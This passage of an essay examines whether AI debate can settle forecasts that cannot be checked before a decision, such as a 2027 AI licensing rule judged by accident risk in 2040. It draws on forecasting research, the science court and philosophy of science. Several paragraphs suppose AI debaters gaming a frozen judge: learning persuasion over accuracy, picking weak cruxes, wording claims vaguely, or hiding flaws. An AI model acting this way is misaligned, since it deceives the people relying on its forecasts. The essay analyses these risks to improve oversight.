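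Training the debaters against a frozen judge could teach them persuasion even if the judge had learned to recognise accuracy. On resolved questions, developers would notice the judge's mistake and could retrain it. Without outcomes, they would see only that the debaters were winning more often and might take this for better forecasting.

The Anthropic experiment shows part of this weakness. After training, differences in strength between the two debaters affected the judge less, but they still seriously reduced its accuracy, and a stronger debater could win with the wrong answer fairly often.

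The update proposes a harder test, in which researchers freeze the judge and train debaters on a new type of task to which the researchers know the answers. For forecasts, they could train the judge on questions that resolve within weeks and test it on questions that take two years, including some about AI. If the judge's accuracy fell steadily as the deadlines grew longer, there would be little reason to trust its judgments of forecasts about 2040. Anthropic's broader plan also allowed a debate to end undecided when neither side had made a complete case, which may be the right outcome for many long-range questions.

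### Near-term cruxes

Two debaters who disagree about 2040 may also disagree about something that people can check before the decision. A crux is a subsidiary question whose answer would change the debaters' views on the main one. The judge asks both debaters how likely they would consider the 2040 outcome under each possible answer to the crux, waits for the answer, and sees whose view it supports.

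As an example with invented figures, suppose the crux is whether independent inspectors will find a seriously dangerous model in the next six months.

| | Worried debater | Sceptical debater |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that inspectors find one | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of a major accident by 2040 if they do | 16% | 6% |
| Chance of a major accident by 2040 if they do not | 8% | 1% |
| Overall chance of a major accident by 2040 | 12% | 2% |

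The debaters begin 10 percentage points apart. If the inspectors find such a model, the gap stays at 10 points, because both debaters raise their estimates. If they don't, it falls to 7. Taking the average of the two debaters' probabilities for the crux, 35%, the expected gap is

0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 7 ≈ 8 points.

This crux should therefore close about a fifth of the gap. In practice, people who disagree about AI risk have struggled to find one that would close nearly as much.

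In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to locate their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the results. Eleven participants were worried about AI, and eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking by video. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours, and the median worried participant for 31.

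The two groups of participants began with median forecasts of 25% and 0.10% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and ended at 20% and 0.12%. Many participants said the project's arguments had not caused their changes. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so a simple misunderstanding does not explain why they stayed so far apart.

The participants proposed cruxes, usually questions that would resolve by 2030. The researchers ranked these by how much the answers were expected to change each group's forecast (value of information) and narrow the gap between the groups (value of discrimination). For the median pair of opponents, one of the best cruxes was expected to close 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or about 5%.

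Even a long list of cruxes would close the gap slowly. Ten independent cruxes that each closed 5% of the remaining gap would leave about 60% of it. Real cruxes also overlap. An AI system that can copy itself to other computers can probably also write software on its own, so learning the second fact after the first would change people's views less than learning it alone.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could replicate itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics put little trust in long theoretical arguments, but said such a demonstration would shift their views. The worried group said it would be less worried if years passed without one. Near-term economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities were weak cruxes, although people often argue about them.

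Much of the dispute was about the pace of change after 2030. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. They could therefore agree about most events before 2030 and still disagree about 2100.

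A debater could exploit this by choosing cruxes it expects to win but that matter little to the main question. It might correctly predict next year's benchmark scores and then claim that this supports its forecast of accidents in 2040. The judge can make this harder by having both debaters state in advance how much each answer would change their forecasts. If neither forecast would change much, the judge knows the crux is weak. But a debater can also exaggerate how much an answer would matter, and the 16% and 8% in the example cannot be checked against an outcome.

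### Consistency checks

A judge can test a forecaster immediately by asking related questions and looking for contradictions. Suppose a debater gives these probabilities:

- 60% that the government adopts the licensing rule
- 12% for a major accident by 2040 if it does
- 15% for a major accident by 2040 if it does not
- 10% for a major accident by 2040 overall

The first three figures imply an overall chance of

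0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 15% = 13.2%.

If the 12% and 15% are right, the 10% must be wrong. Any weighted average of the two lies between them, whatever the chance that the government adopts the rule.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) measures how bad a contradiction is by how much someone could win by betting against it. If a forecaster gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the same election, a gambler can sell the forecaster a bet on each party for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if that party wins. The gambler collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

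Their actual measure uses a logarithmic betting rule. If p is the probability of an event and q is the probability that it does not happen, the guaranteed profit is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This is zero when p and q add up to 100%. It is about 0.01 for 50% and 60%, and about 0.06 for 89% and 1%, although both sums are ten points away from 100%. The second pair is worse because the forecaster nearly ruled out an outcome in one answer but implied an 11% chance of it in the other.

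Paleka and colleagues ran ten kinds of consistency check on about a dozen forecasters built from language models. They compared the results with the forecasters' Brier scores on questions from forecasting websites and news articles that resolved in 2024. In the table, a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Website questions | News questions |
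|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities fit together | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "Yes" and "no" add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording leaves the forecast unchanged | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "A or B" fits the separate forecasts for A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Contradictions among conditional probabilities were a good sign of poor forecasting, but some other kinds of contradiction were weak signs. Models that are better at one task also tend to be better at others. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not far below the combined figures. The differences between correlations are uncertain because there were so few forecasters, and several were versions of the same model. The researchers excluded models that did worse than always guessing 50%.

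To test whether inconsistency caused the errors, the researchers adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to make them more consistent with one another. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably become more accurate or pass other checks more often.

In the licensing example, the debater can pass the consistency check either by raising the overall figure from 10% to 13.2% or by lowering the two conditional figures. If the evidence supports 10%, raising it makes the debater consistent but less accurate. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question also passes several of the checks.

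Within a single debate, the evidence from consistency is weaker still. The correlations come from comparing models over hundreds of sets of questions, while a judge might see only a dozen probabilities from each side. Two debaters that are copies of the same model would probably be about equally consistent. And a debater that knows about the checks can calculate all its probabilities from one computer model of the AI industry. They would then agree perfectly even if that model were badly wrong.

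Consistency checks would still catch careless mistakes and make it harder for a debater to change its figures from one speech to the next. Paleka and colleagues have built 3,000 checks from questions that resolve in 2028, when researchers can test whether consistency predicts accuracy over several years.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Reciprocal scoring replaces the outcome with the judgment of other forecasters. Karger and colleagues divide people with strong forecasting records into two teams that cannot communicate. Everyone forecasts the same question, and each person's reward depends on the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. A forecaster who says 10% when the other team's median is 8% receives a penalty of (0.10 − 0.08)² = 0.0004.

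Under this rule, forecasters do best by submitting the median they expect from the other team. If they know that the other team is able and hard-working, they should expect it to find the same evidence and draw sensible conclusions, so their best prediction of its median is also their best estimate of the truth.

The argument fails if everyone expects little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could all say zero without any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group always works hard, and expect hard work to lead everyone to the same figure, they have to work hard too to win the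 prize.

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021. Their questions covered subjects such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases, and would resolve at the end of the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The error scores in the table use a common scale on which lower is better.

| Group | How participants could win $100 | Median error score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
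| Outcome scoring | Being closest to the outcomes | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | Being closest to a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Control | Random draw | −0.34 | 37 minutes |

Reciprocal scoring produced almost the same accuracy as scoring against the outcomes, and both did better than the random-draw control. On a second measure, which included participants' forecasts of the whole range of possible results, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than outcome scoring (−0.51 against −0.61, where lower is better) but still better than the control (−0.32).

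These results are encouraging, but the superforecasters on the experiment's panel were competing for a bonus that depended on the actual outcomes, which gave them their own reason to be accurate. Participants who tried to match them were therefore aiming at forecasts tied to events four weeks away. A panel forecasting accidents in 2040 would lack this tie to outcomes, unless its members' habits from short-run questions carried over.

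In a second study, two teams of twelve skilled forecasters estimated how 13 American policies or combinations of policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. This is closer to the minister's question, because nobody could observe the same year with and without each policy. The teams converged on a ranking of the policies, and Karger and colleagues say it holds up well in hindsight. But each forecaster earned more by agreeing with the other team, so their agreement alone is not evidence that the ranking was right.

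A forecaster might also have reason to report something false. Someone who believes the risk is 10% but expects the other team to say 4% does best by saying 4%. Karger and colleagues answer that superforecasters have little reason to expect bias from one another. They have a similar answer for private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But a debater that had noticed a flaw in everyone's reasoning would still have to hide it to score well.

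When forecasters share an error, reciprocal scoring can reward the worse forecast, as the Olympiad forecasts illustrate. Suppose someone in 2022 had given a 30% chance to the result that AI achieved in 2025, and had been scored against the superforecasters' 2.3%. The penalty would have been 0.077, while a forecaster who copied the 2.3% would have had none. Scored against the outcome, the 30% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49, which is better than the 2.3% forecast's 0.95.

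Copying a crowd can reduce accuracy even when its forecasts are usually good. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an automated search for instructions that would make GPT-4.1 match the average forecast of Metaculus users. The chosen instructions matched that average better than the original ones but did worse on about 350 live questions, averaging 2.76 points per question against the originals' 4.71. The cause is unknown. ForecastBench also scores some unresolved questions against the crowd's latest forecast, on the grounds that crowds become more accurate as the deadline approaches. For a question about 2040, that improvement would come years after the decision.

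If the panel of forecasters read the licensing debate, a persuasive debater could mislead them and then earn a good score for agreeing with them. The panel should therefore do its own research without seeing the debate. Even then, the panel and the debater may have absorbed the same assumptions from popular scenarios, and AI systems trained on similar text may share more errors than people do.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock nevertheless recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range risks. They argue that it would be valuable even if the gains were modest and limited to plans for the next one to five years, because so many lives are at stake. That is a reasonable case for trying the method, but the minister needs a thirteen-year forecast.

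### Markets that end without an outcome

Forecasters who work one after another can correct earlier mistakes, which separate panels cannot do. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market around this idea. Each participant sees the earlier forecasts and adds a new one. The market has some chance of ending after each forecast, and when it ends, all but a few participants are paid according to how close they came to the last forecast.

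If a participant says p and the last forecast is r, the payment depends on

r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p).

The participant does best by setting p equal to the expected value of r. Suppose you believe the risk of an accident is 10%. Someone with more information will give a forecast later, and you think there is a one-third chance they will say 20% and a two-thirds chance they will say 5%. Their expected forecast is 10%, the same as yours, so you do best by reporting what you believe. The same result holds whenever the later participant knows everything you know and reports honestly.

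The last participant's honesty is crucial. If everybody expects the market to end at 3%, even someone who believes 10% earns the most by saying 3%. A vivid story told at the start could move the market, and later participants might repeat its figure only because they expect others to believe it.

Lehmann makes a similar objection to ordinary prediction markets that pay out according to their own final price. The contracts are worth only what other traders will pay, so the market is a bubble from the start. One such market correctly predicted 75% of the results of repeated experiments, but Lehmann points out that this is no evidence for the method, because the traders thought they would be paid according to the real results. The organisers switched to final prices only when the experiments took too long. Srinivasan and colleagues' design gives participants a better reason to be honest, but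 the argument for it is mathematical, and it needs participants who bring new evidence instead of guessing what others will say.

### Using several substitutes together

A judge could combine these methods and require a debater to pass them all. This would catch more bad forecasts than any one method, but all the methods can miss the same bad forecast. In 2022, a debater who expected AI to improve slowly could have had a good record on other subjects, given perfectly consistent probabilities and agreed with a panel of superforecasters. It would still have been wrong about the Olympiad. The table shows what each method is likely to catch and miss in the licensing debate.

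| Substitute | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | Poor forecasting on past questions | Errors that appear only over long periods or in new conditions |
| Judge trained on resolved questions | Arguments that resemble past failures | Imitations of successful arguments, or a change in which arguments work |
| Near-term crux | Wrong expectations about events before the decision | Wrong expectations about what follows from those events |
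| Consistency check | Probabilities that contradict each other | Probabilities that fit together but are all wrong |
| Reciprocal scoring | Forecasts far from what other skilled people conclude | Errors the panel shares, or knowledge it lacks |
| Self-resolving market | Errors that later, better-informed participants correct | Errors that the last participant believes or repeats |

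## Whether the factual question becomes a matter of judgment again

Even a minister who used all of these substitutes would end up choosing between forecasts that nobody can check against the events of 2040. That raises a doubt about dividing the decision into a factual branch and a value branch in the first place. The doubt amounts to an argument in four steps:

1. People separate questions of fact from questions of value so that evidence can settle the factual ones.
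2. Evidence cannot settle the factual question about licensing before the minister has to decide.
3. The judge can therefore only weigh how plausible each side's forecast is.
4. Weighing plausibility is the kind of judgment that people hoped to avoid by separating the questions.

If every step of this argument is correct, the division achieves nothing, and the minister might as well ask a trusted adviser which policy seems wiser. We can call this the collapse argument, because the factual branch collapses back into opinion.

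American scientists faced the same difficulty in the 1960s and 1970s, in disputes over nuclear reactors and supersonic airliners. Some proposed a remedy much like AI debate, with human experts as the debaters. What happened to that proposal helps test the argument.

### Questions of fact that science cannot answer

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg called questions "trans-scientific" if they concern facts and can be stated in scientific language but science cannot answer them. One example was the effect of weak radiation on mice. Experiments with strong X-rays had shown that a dose of 30 roentgens doubles the mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, a dose close to what regulators then accepted for the public each year would raise the rate by half a percent. Confirming that increase with 95% confidence would take about eight billion mice.

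Another example was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers estimated it by combining component failure rates, which they could test, and arrived at figures such as one in ten million per reactor per year. But they could not prove that they had thought of every way a reactor might fail. Checking the figure directly might require running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and even if the figure were correct, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no accident in that time.

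Weinberg's trans-scientific questions also include predictions of what particular people will do, such as President Kennedy's estimate of how Khrushchev would behave during the Cuban missile crisis. The licensing question is trans-scientific both because major accidents are rare and because the rule's effect depends on what the heads of a few companies decide.

A published letter replying to Weinberg, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, pointed out that he had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The difference matters to the collapse argument because a minister can sometimes wait for an answer to the second kind, or adopt a policy that allows for learning it later.

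Weinberg used the same word for some questions of value, such as which field of science deserves more money, but he kept these separate from questions of fact by recommending different procedures for them. His example was a proposed supersonic airliner. Scientists could settle whether more sunlight causes more skin cancer. A formal hearing between opposing experts might help with the less certain question of whether the aircraft's exhaust would thin the ozone layer. Whether to build the aircraft was a political decision.

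Weinberg favoured something like debate for the questions on which an AI judge has least to check. He expected less from it than the researchers who proposed AI debate, whose case depends on opponents exposing flaws that the judge can recognise. He thought a hearing would push experts to admit the limits of their knowledge. He complained that neither side in the dispute over weak radiation had been willing to say that nobody could resolve it.

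AI debaters might not make that admission honestly either. A losing debater gains by saying that nobody can know, because this moves the judge back towards even odds. A winning one gains by denying it, so the judge would have to work out which of them is right.

Weinberg also noticed that unlikely reactor accidents seemed more plausible once people discussed them in public, as one would expect from the experiments on detailed scenarios. He still thought public debate had made American reactors safer.

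### The science court

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz wanted an institution that would rule on disputed facts. Journalists called it the science court. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) describes his 1967 proposal that government should separate the scientific part of a decision from the moral and political part, keep judges separate from advocates, and publish the results. He added cross-examination in 1975.

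A task force under President Ford worked out the details in 1976. Interested groups would apply to act as advocates. Each side would list its factual claims, and the court would first record those that both sides accepted. The advocates would then argue the rest before scientists from neighbouring fields, who would rule on each claim or report that there was no basis for a finding. Kantrowitz (1977) stressed in *Science Court Experiment* that the court would make no policy decisions or recommendations. In the licensing example, it would have handled the factual branch and left the value branch to elected politicians.

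About 250 people discussed the plan at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976, and by January the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had endorsed a trial. Then Jimmy Carter replaced Ford as president, official interest faded, and nobody ever ran the full experiment.

The closest thing to a public test was a dispute over a high-voltage power line that two utilities wanted to build across Minnesota farmland. According to Physics Today's *DOE uses science-court concept; Minnesota does not* (1978), the governor offered a science court on health and safety. The farmers wanted it to also consider whether anyone needed the line and whether the utilities should be able to take their land, and they wanted the governor as judge. He refused, and the court never met. Barry Casper and Paul Wellstone, who interviewed the farmers, concluded that health had never been their main concern.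 The farmers objected to losing land without their consent, and a ruling on the line's biological effects would not have resolved that objection.

A private test in 1977 went better. The body that became the Department of Energy used a similar procedure to assess eleven designs for fusion reactors. Scientists defended designs they had usually helped to develop, critics looked for weaknesses, and a panel scored the results. The organiser told Physics Today that the participants behaved more like scientists than lawyers, and that critics sometimes accepted a design when its advocates produced convincing evidence. Those critics were not rewarded for winning, whereas a zero-sum debate penalises a debater who concedes. The panel also scored how desirable each reactor would be, which is partly a question of value.

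### Separating the facts without settling them

The sociologist Allan Mazur, a member of the task force, tested only one part of the plan, whether a referee could get hostile experts to state their factual disagreements clearly. *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981) describes the attempt, which concerned power lines in New York State. Marino and Becker were themselves the experts who warned of a health hazard.

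Marino and Becker's first list of claims included the statement that nobody could show the likely biological effects of the lines to be harmless. Experts on the other side complained that no study could refute this. Marino and Becker then made a more specific claim, that people exposed to a line of a given design for as little as five years would differ from unexposed people in growth, signs of stress, heart and nerve function, and behaviour. A study could in principle test that. The exchange also revealed that one opponent did not hold a view Marino and Becker had attributed to him. The two sides had had almost no direct contact during about three years of conflict. But when Mazur tried to arrange a debate about the revised claims, the experts who thought the lines safe would not take part.

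Advocates have good reasons to word claims loosely. Mazur and colleagues quote a scientist who claimed that supersonic aircraft would reduce the ozone layer by "up to 20 percent". Even a tiny reduction would make this true. An AI debater could learn to say that licensing "could prevent up to half of all accidents", which sounds like a forecast but rules out almost nothing.

Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, reviewed this trial and a few university hearings that Kantrowitz had run on subjects such as chemical waste at Love Canal and the "Star Wars" missile defence plan. He reported that separating facts from policy had never been a serious problem, and that the experts disagreed about fewer facts than anyone had expected. But existing knowledge could not resolve any of the disagreements that remained, usually because nobody had suitable data. The judges would have had nothing to rule on,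 so Mazur proposed dropping them and keeping only a referee.

These trials were small, and Mazur had helped to design the science court, but his experience supports one step of the collapse argument, because evidence did not settle the questions left after both sides had agreed on everything they could. It also weakens another step, since separating facts from values still gave policymakers a list of agreed facts and a shorter list of open questions. People therefore have reasons to separate the two even when they don't expect evidence to settle every fact.

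Mazur's remedy would help a minister more than it would help someone training AI debaters. The minister can use the two lists without a verdict, but debate training needs a judge to name a winner or give a score as the reward. If existing knowledge cannot resolve the question, the judge would have to base that reward on what seems plausible.

### What the critics said

Jurs reports that several critics thought the separation impossible. Casper argued that someone has to choose which facts the court will consider, and that this choice generally depends on political values. The Minnesota dispute supports his argument, since the two sides could not agree on what the court should discuss. Mazur's success does not contradict it, because he tested whether experts could state a factual disagreement clearly, not whether that disagreement mattered most. The same objection applies to AI debate, because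 whoever decides that the licensing debate will be about accidents, and not about the concentration of power or the freedom to do research, makes a choice for the minister.

Other critics objected to the use of advocates, arguing that an adversarial hearing rewards winning more than searching for the truth. The lawyer Abraham Sofaer thought such hearings especially unsuited to finding scientific truth, because their rules are meant to ensure fairness. Albert Matheny and Bruce Williams warned that a fair hearing could make its verdict seem more valid than it was. That danger is greater for forecasts, because no later experiment would correct the verdict. The fusion review suggests that experts can take opposing roles without performing for an audience, but its participants were specialists talking to other specialists, who could recognise a bad argument.

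Richard Talbott also saw a problem with the judges, since anyone who knows enough to understand the dispute has probably already formed a firm view of it. The task force's answer was to choose judges from neighbouring fields. If an AI judge is trained on much the same text as the debaters, it may not be possible to choose one from a different field.

### Estimating a risk and choosing a policy

The last step of the collapse argument relies on using "judgment" in two senses. Giving an accident a 10% chance is a judgment about what will happen, whereas deciding that avoiding it is worth a year's delay is a judgment about what matters. Neither can be settled just by looking something up, but a forecast can be wrong whatever the forecaster prefers. For example, a minister who badly wants licensing to work has no more reason to expect that it will.

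Philosophers have questioned how clean this distinction is. The philosopher Heather Douglas recounts that several of them noticed in the 1950s and 1960s that logic and evidence alone do not determine which theory a scientist should accept. Richard Rudner gave the best-known version of the problem in 1953. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more evidence that a drug is safe than that a belt buckle is sound.

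Richard Jeffrey answered in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and leave others to decide what to do. His argument favours debates in which the judge gives a probability rather than picking a side. A minister who is told that licensing reduces risk by 3 points can decide whether that is enough, whereas a judge who declares only that licensing "works" has already made that decision for the minister.

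Rudner had anticipated this answer. Someone who reports a probability of 10% has still accepted that 10% is the right figure and decided to stop looking for evidence. These decisions make little difference when there is plenty of data, but when there is almost none, a cautious judge might settle on 15% and a relaxed one on 5%, each influenced by which error they would regret more.

An experimenter could measure this influence without an answer key. Two groups of judges would read the same debate about the chance of an accident, but one group would first be told that the licensing office will cost taxpayers very little, and the other that it will cost a great deal. The cost to taxpayers should not affect the chance of an accident, so if the second group gave systematically lower estimates of how much licensing reduces that chance, their view of the policy would be shaping their forecasts.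 The experimenter would have to avoid mentioning costs to developers, since those might drive companies abroad and so change the chance of an accident.

### Asking which answer is better

Debate rules can also bring values back into the factual branch. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes rules that OpenAI developed with human debaters in late 2019. One debater defends a claim, the other raises an objection, and the judge decides whether the claim together with the objection is "more accurate and helpful" than the claim alone. Later rules from the same project had debaters argue about which of two answers is better, because whether a statement is true can depend on how people define its terms.

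The change solves a problem, because a judge who looked only for truth would have to accept "An accident may or may not happen", which is true but useless. But helpfulness depends on what somebody wants to do. Suppose one debater says that the licence would lower the risk from 10% to 7%, and the other objects that this ignores the delay to medical research. The objection may well make the answer more helpful to a minister, so the second debater could win without addressing the chance of an accident. The minister might then read the verdict as evidence that the forecast was wrong.

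Barnes and colleagues tried to choose questions where this would not matter. They used physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. They wanted questions with one clearly right answer for anyone who understood the problem, and they dropped some when they found a reasonable case for another answer. They also avoided questions whose answers the debaters knew only from observation. A puzzle about slinky springs failed because videos showed what the spring did, but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation. Forecasters often know things this way, from having seen what usually happens.

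The OpenAI rules also treat an argument as correct if the opponent cannot show a flaw in it. Barnes and colleagues knew that a dishonest debater could exploit this with an argument too large for the opponent to search for flaws. In a debate over a forecast, even a short argument can be impossible to refute. Nobody in 2027 can point to a flaw in "developers will respond to licences by moving abroad" or in "developers will stay". The rules therefore favour whichever claim stands by default, regardless of its merits.

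Organisers could limit the damage by having the judge answer two questions separately. The first would be how probable an event is, with the event described in fixed wording, and only this answer would count in the factual branch and determine the debaters' reward. The second would be what else the minister ought to know. The judge could then include the point about medical research without letting it change the forecast, though separating the questions would not help the judge find the right probability.

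### The licensing question in parts

Evidence can settle some parts of the licensing question but not others. The table breaks the question into six claims, with invented figures. "Large runs" are training runs big enough to need a licence if they take place in the country. In "trials", officials plant dangerous faults in models to see whether inspectors find them.

| Claim | When someone can check it | Central figure | Range |
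|---|---|---|---|
| C: share of large runs that the rule would cover | Now | 80% | None |
| M: share of covered runs that move abroad because of the rule | By 2030 | 10% | 5% to 30% |
| F: share of planted faults that inspectors find | By 2030 | 60% | 30% to 80% |
| R: chance of a major accident by 2040 without the rule | Never | 10% | 2% to 20% |
| S: share of that risk due to large runs with faults like the planted ones | Never | 75% | 30% to 90% |
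| E: extra risk from a run that moves abroad | Never | 50% | 0% to 200% |

Some of these labels are generous. Officials can run inspection trials without adopting the rule, but they can count departures only if they adopt it.

If developers fix every fault that inspectors find, the rule lowers the chance of an accident by

R × S × C × [(1 − M) × F − M × E].

The first product in the brackets is the benefit from runs that stay and pass through inspection, and the second is the harm from runs that leave. With the central figures, the reduction is

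0.10 × 0.75 × 0.80 × [0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.5] ≈ 0.029,

so the risk falls from 10% to about 7%. The next table shows how far the answer moves when some of the claims vary across their ranges and the rest keep their central figures.

| Claims that vary | Smallest reduction | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Only those checkable by 2030 (M and F) | 0.4 points | 4.4 points |
| Only those nobody can check (R, S and E) | 0.2 points | 7.8 points |
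| All five | −5.6 points (the risk rises) | 10.9 points |

These are extremes in which every varying claim takes its best or worst value at once, so the likely range is narrower. But the uncheckable claims alone can still make the rule almost worthless or extremely valuable. A debater who wanted the licence could argue for a high R and a high S, and no record, trial or calculation would prove either figure wrong.

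Checking can still answer the debaters' original question, whether licensing would lower the chance of an accident. While all five claims are open, the judge cannot tell whether the rule would raise or lower the risk. If both checkable claims have turned out at their central figures by 2030, the rule lowers the risk for every combination of the uncheckable figures in the table. For the rule to be harmful, a move abroad would have to add more than 540% to the risk from a run, making it over six times as dangerous. The size of the effect would remain open.

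How much the remaining uncertainty matters depends on the value branch. An estimated reduction in risk of between 0.2 and 7.8 points is enough to adopt licensing if the minister would accept its costs for any reduction, and enough to reject it if the minister would accept them only for a reduction of 8 points or more. Judgment about the uncheckable claims decides the matter only if the minister's threshold lies within that range. Many reasonable thresholds do, including 1 point.

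Timing weakens this defence of the separation, because the minister has to decide in 2027 and the narrower range only becomes available in 2030. The ranges for the uncheckable claims are also somebody's judgment, and a debater could argue for wider or narrower ones. The list may also leave something out. If licensing led the public to trust AI systems too much, for example, the formula would not include that effect, just as Weinberg's reactor engineers might have missed a way for a reactor to fail.

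The minister may be able to change the policy so that less depends on the forecast. Weinberg described how this happened with radiation from reactors. Nobody could establish the effect of the permitted dose, but engineers learned to build reactors that emitted a hundredth of it or less, and the argument became much less important. Similarly, a licence that expires in 2030 unless the government renews it would postpone the larger decision until after the count of departures and the inspection trials. In 2027, the minister would need to judge only whether three years of licensing are worth the cost.

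### A test that may come later

Events can also test a forecast in a way that they can't test a value. By 2040, everyone will know whether a major accident has happened. No event could show in the same way that a year's delay was too much to accept for the sake of safety, although experience might change how people feel about it. Outcomes can therefore be evidence against a debater's estimate of 10%, at least when it is grouped with many similar forecasts, and this gives the judge a reason to treat the factual branch differently.

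For the licensing question, that connection is weak where the minister most needs it, because nobody will observe the risk under the policy the government rejects. An accident in 2036 might show that one large run had a dangerous fault, but it would not show what share of the risk came from such faults. Claims about either quantity therefore resemble forecasts only in form. The forecasts for 2100 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament suggested that a distant test may also do little to restrain people now.

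Recording the probabilities in 2027 would let someone compare them with events later, but one outcome can hardly show which of two forecasters was more accurate. If the true chance of an accident under the rule were 10%, it would take about 1,080 comparable decisions to show reliably that a debater who said 10% was more accurate than one who said 7%, and no government will ever make that many.

A record of the separate claims would be useful much sooner. If the debater who opposed the licence had put departures at 30%, and only 8% of runs had left by 2030, the next minister would know which part of that case had been wrong and could put the observed figure into the formula. The minister could also see whether the remaining disagreement was about the uncheckable figures or about how large a reduction would justify the licence. But the record would be weaker evidence about the next debater,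 because by 2030 the government would probably be using a different AI system, with no forecasts of its own to compare.
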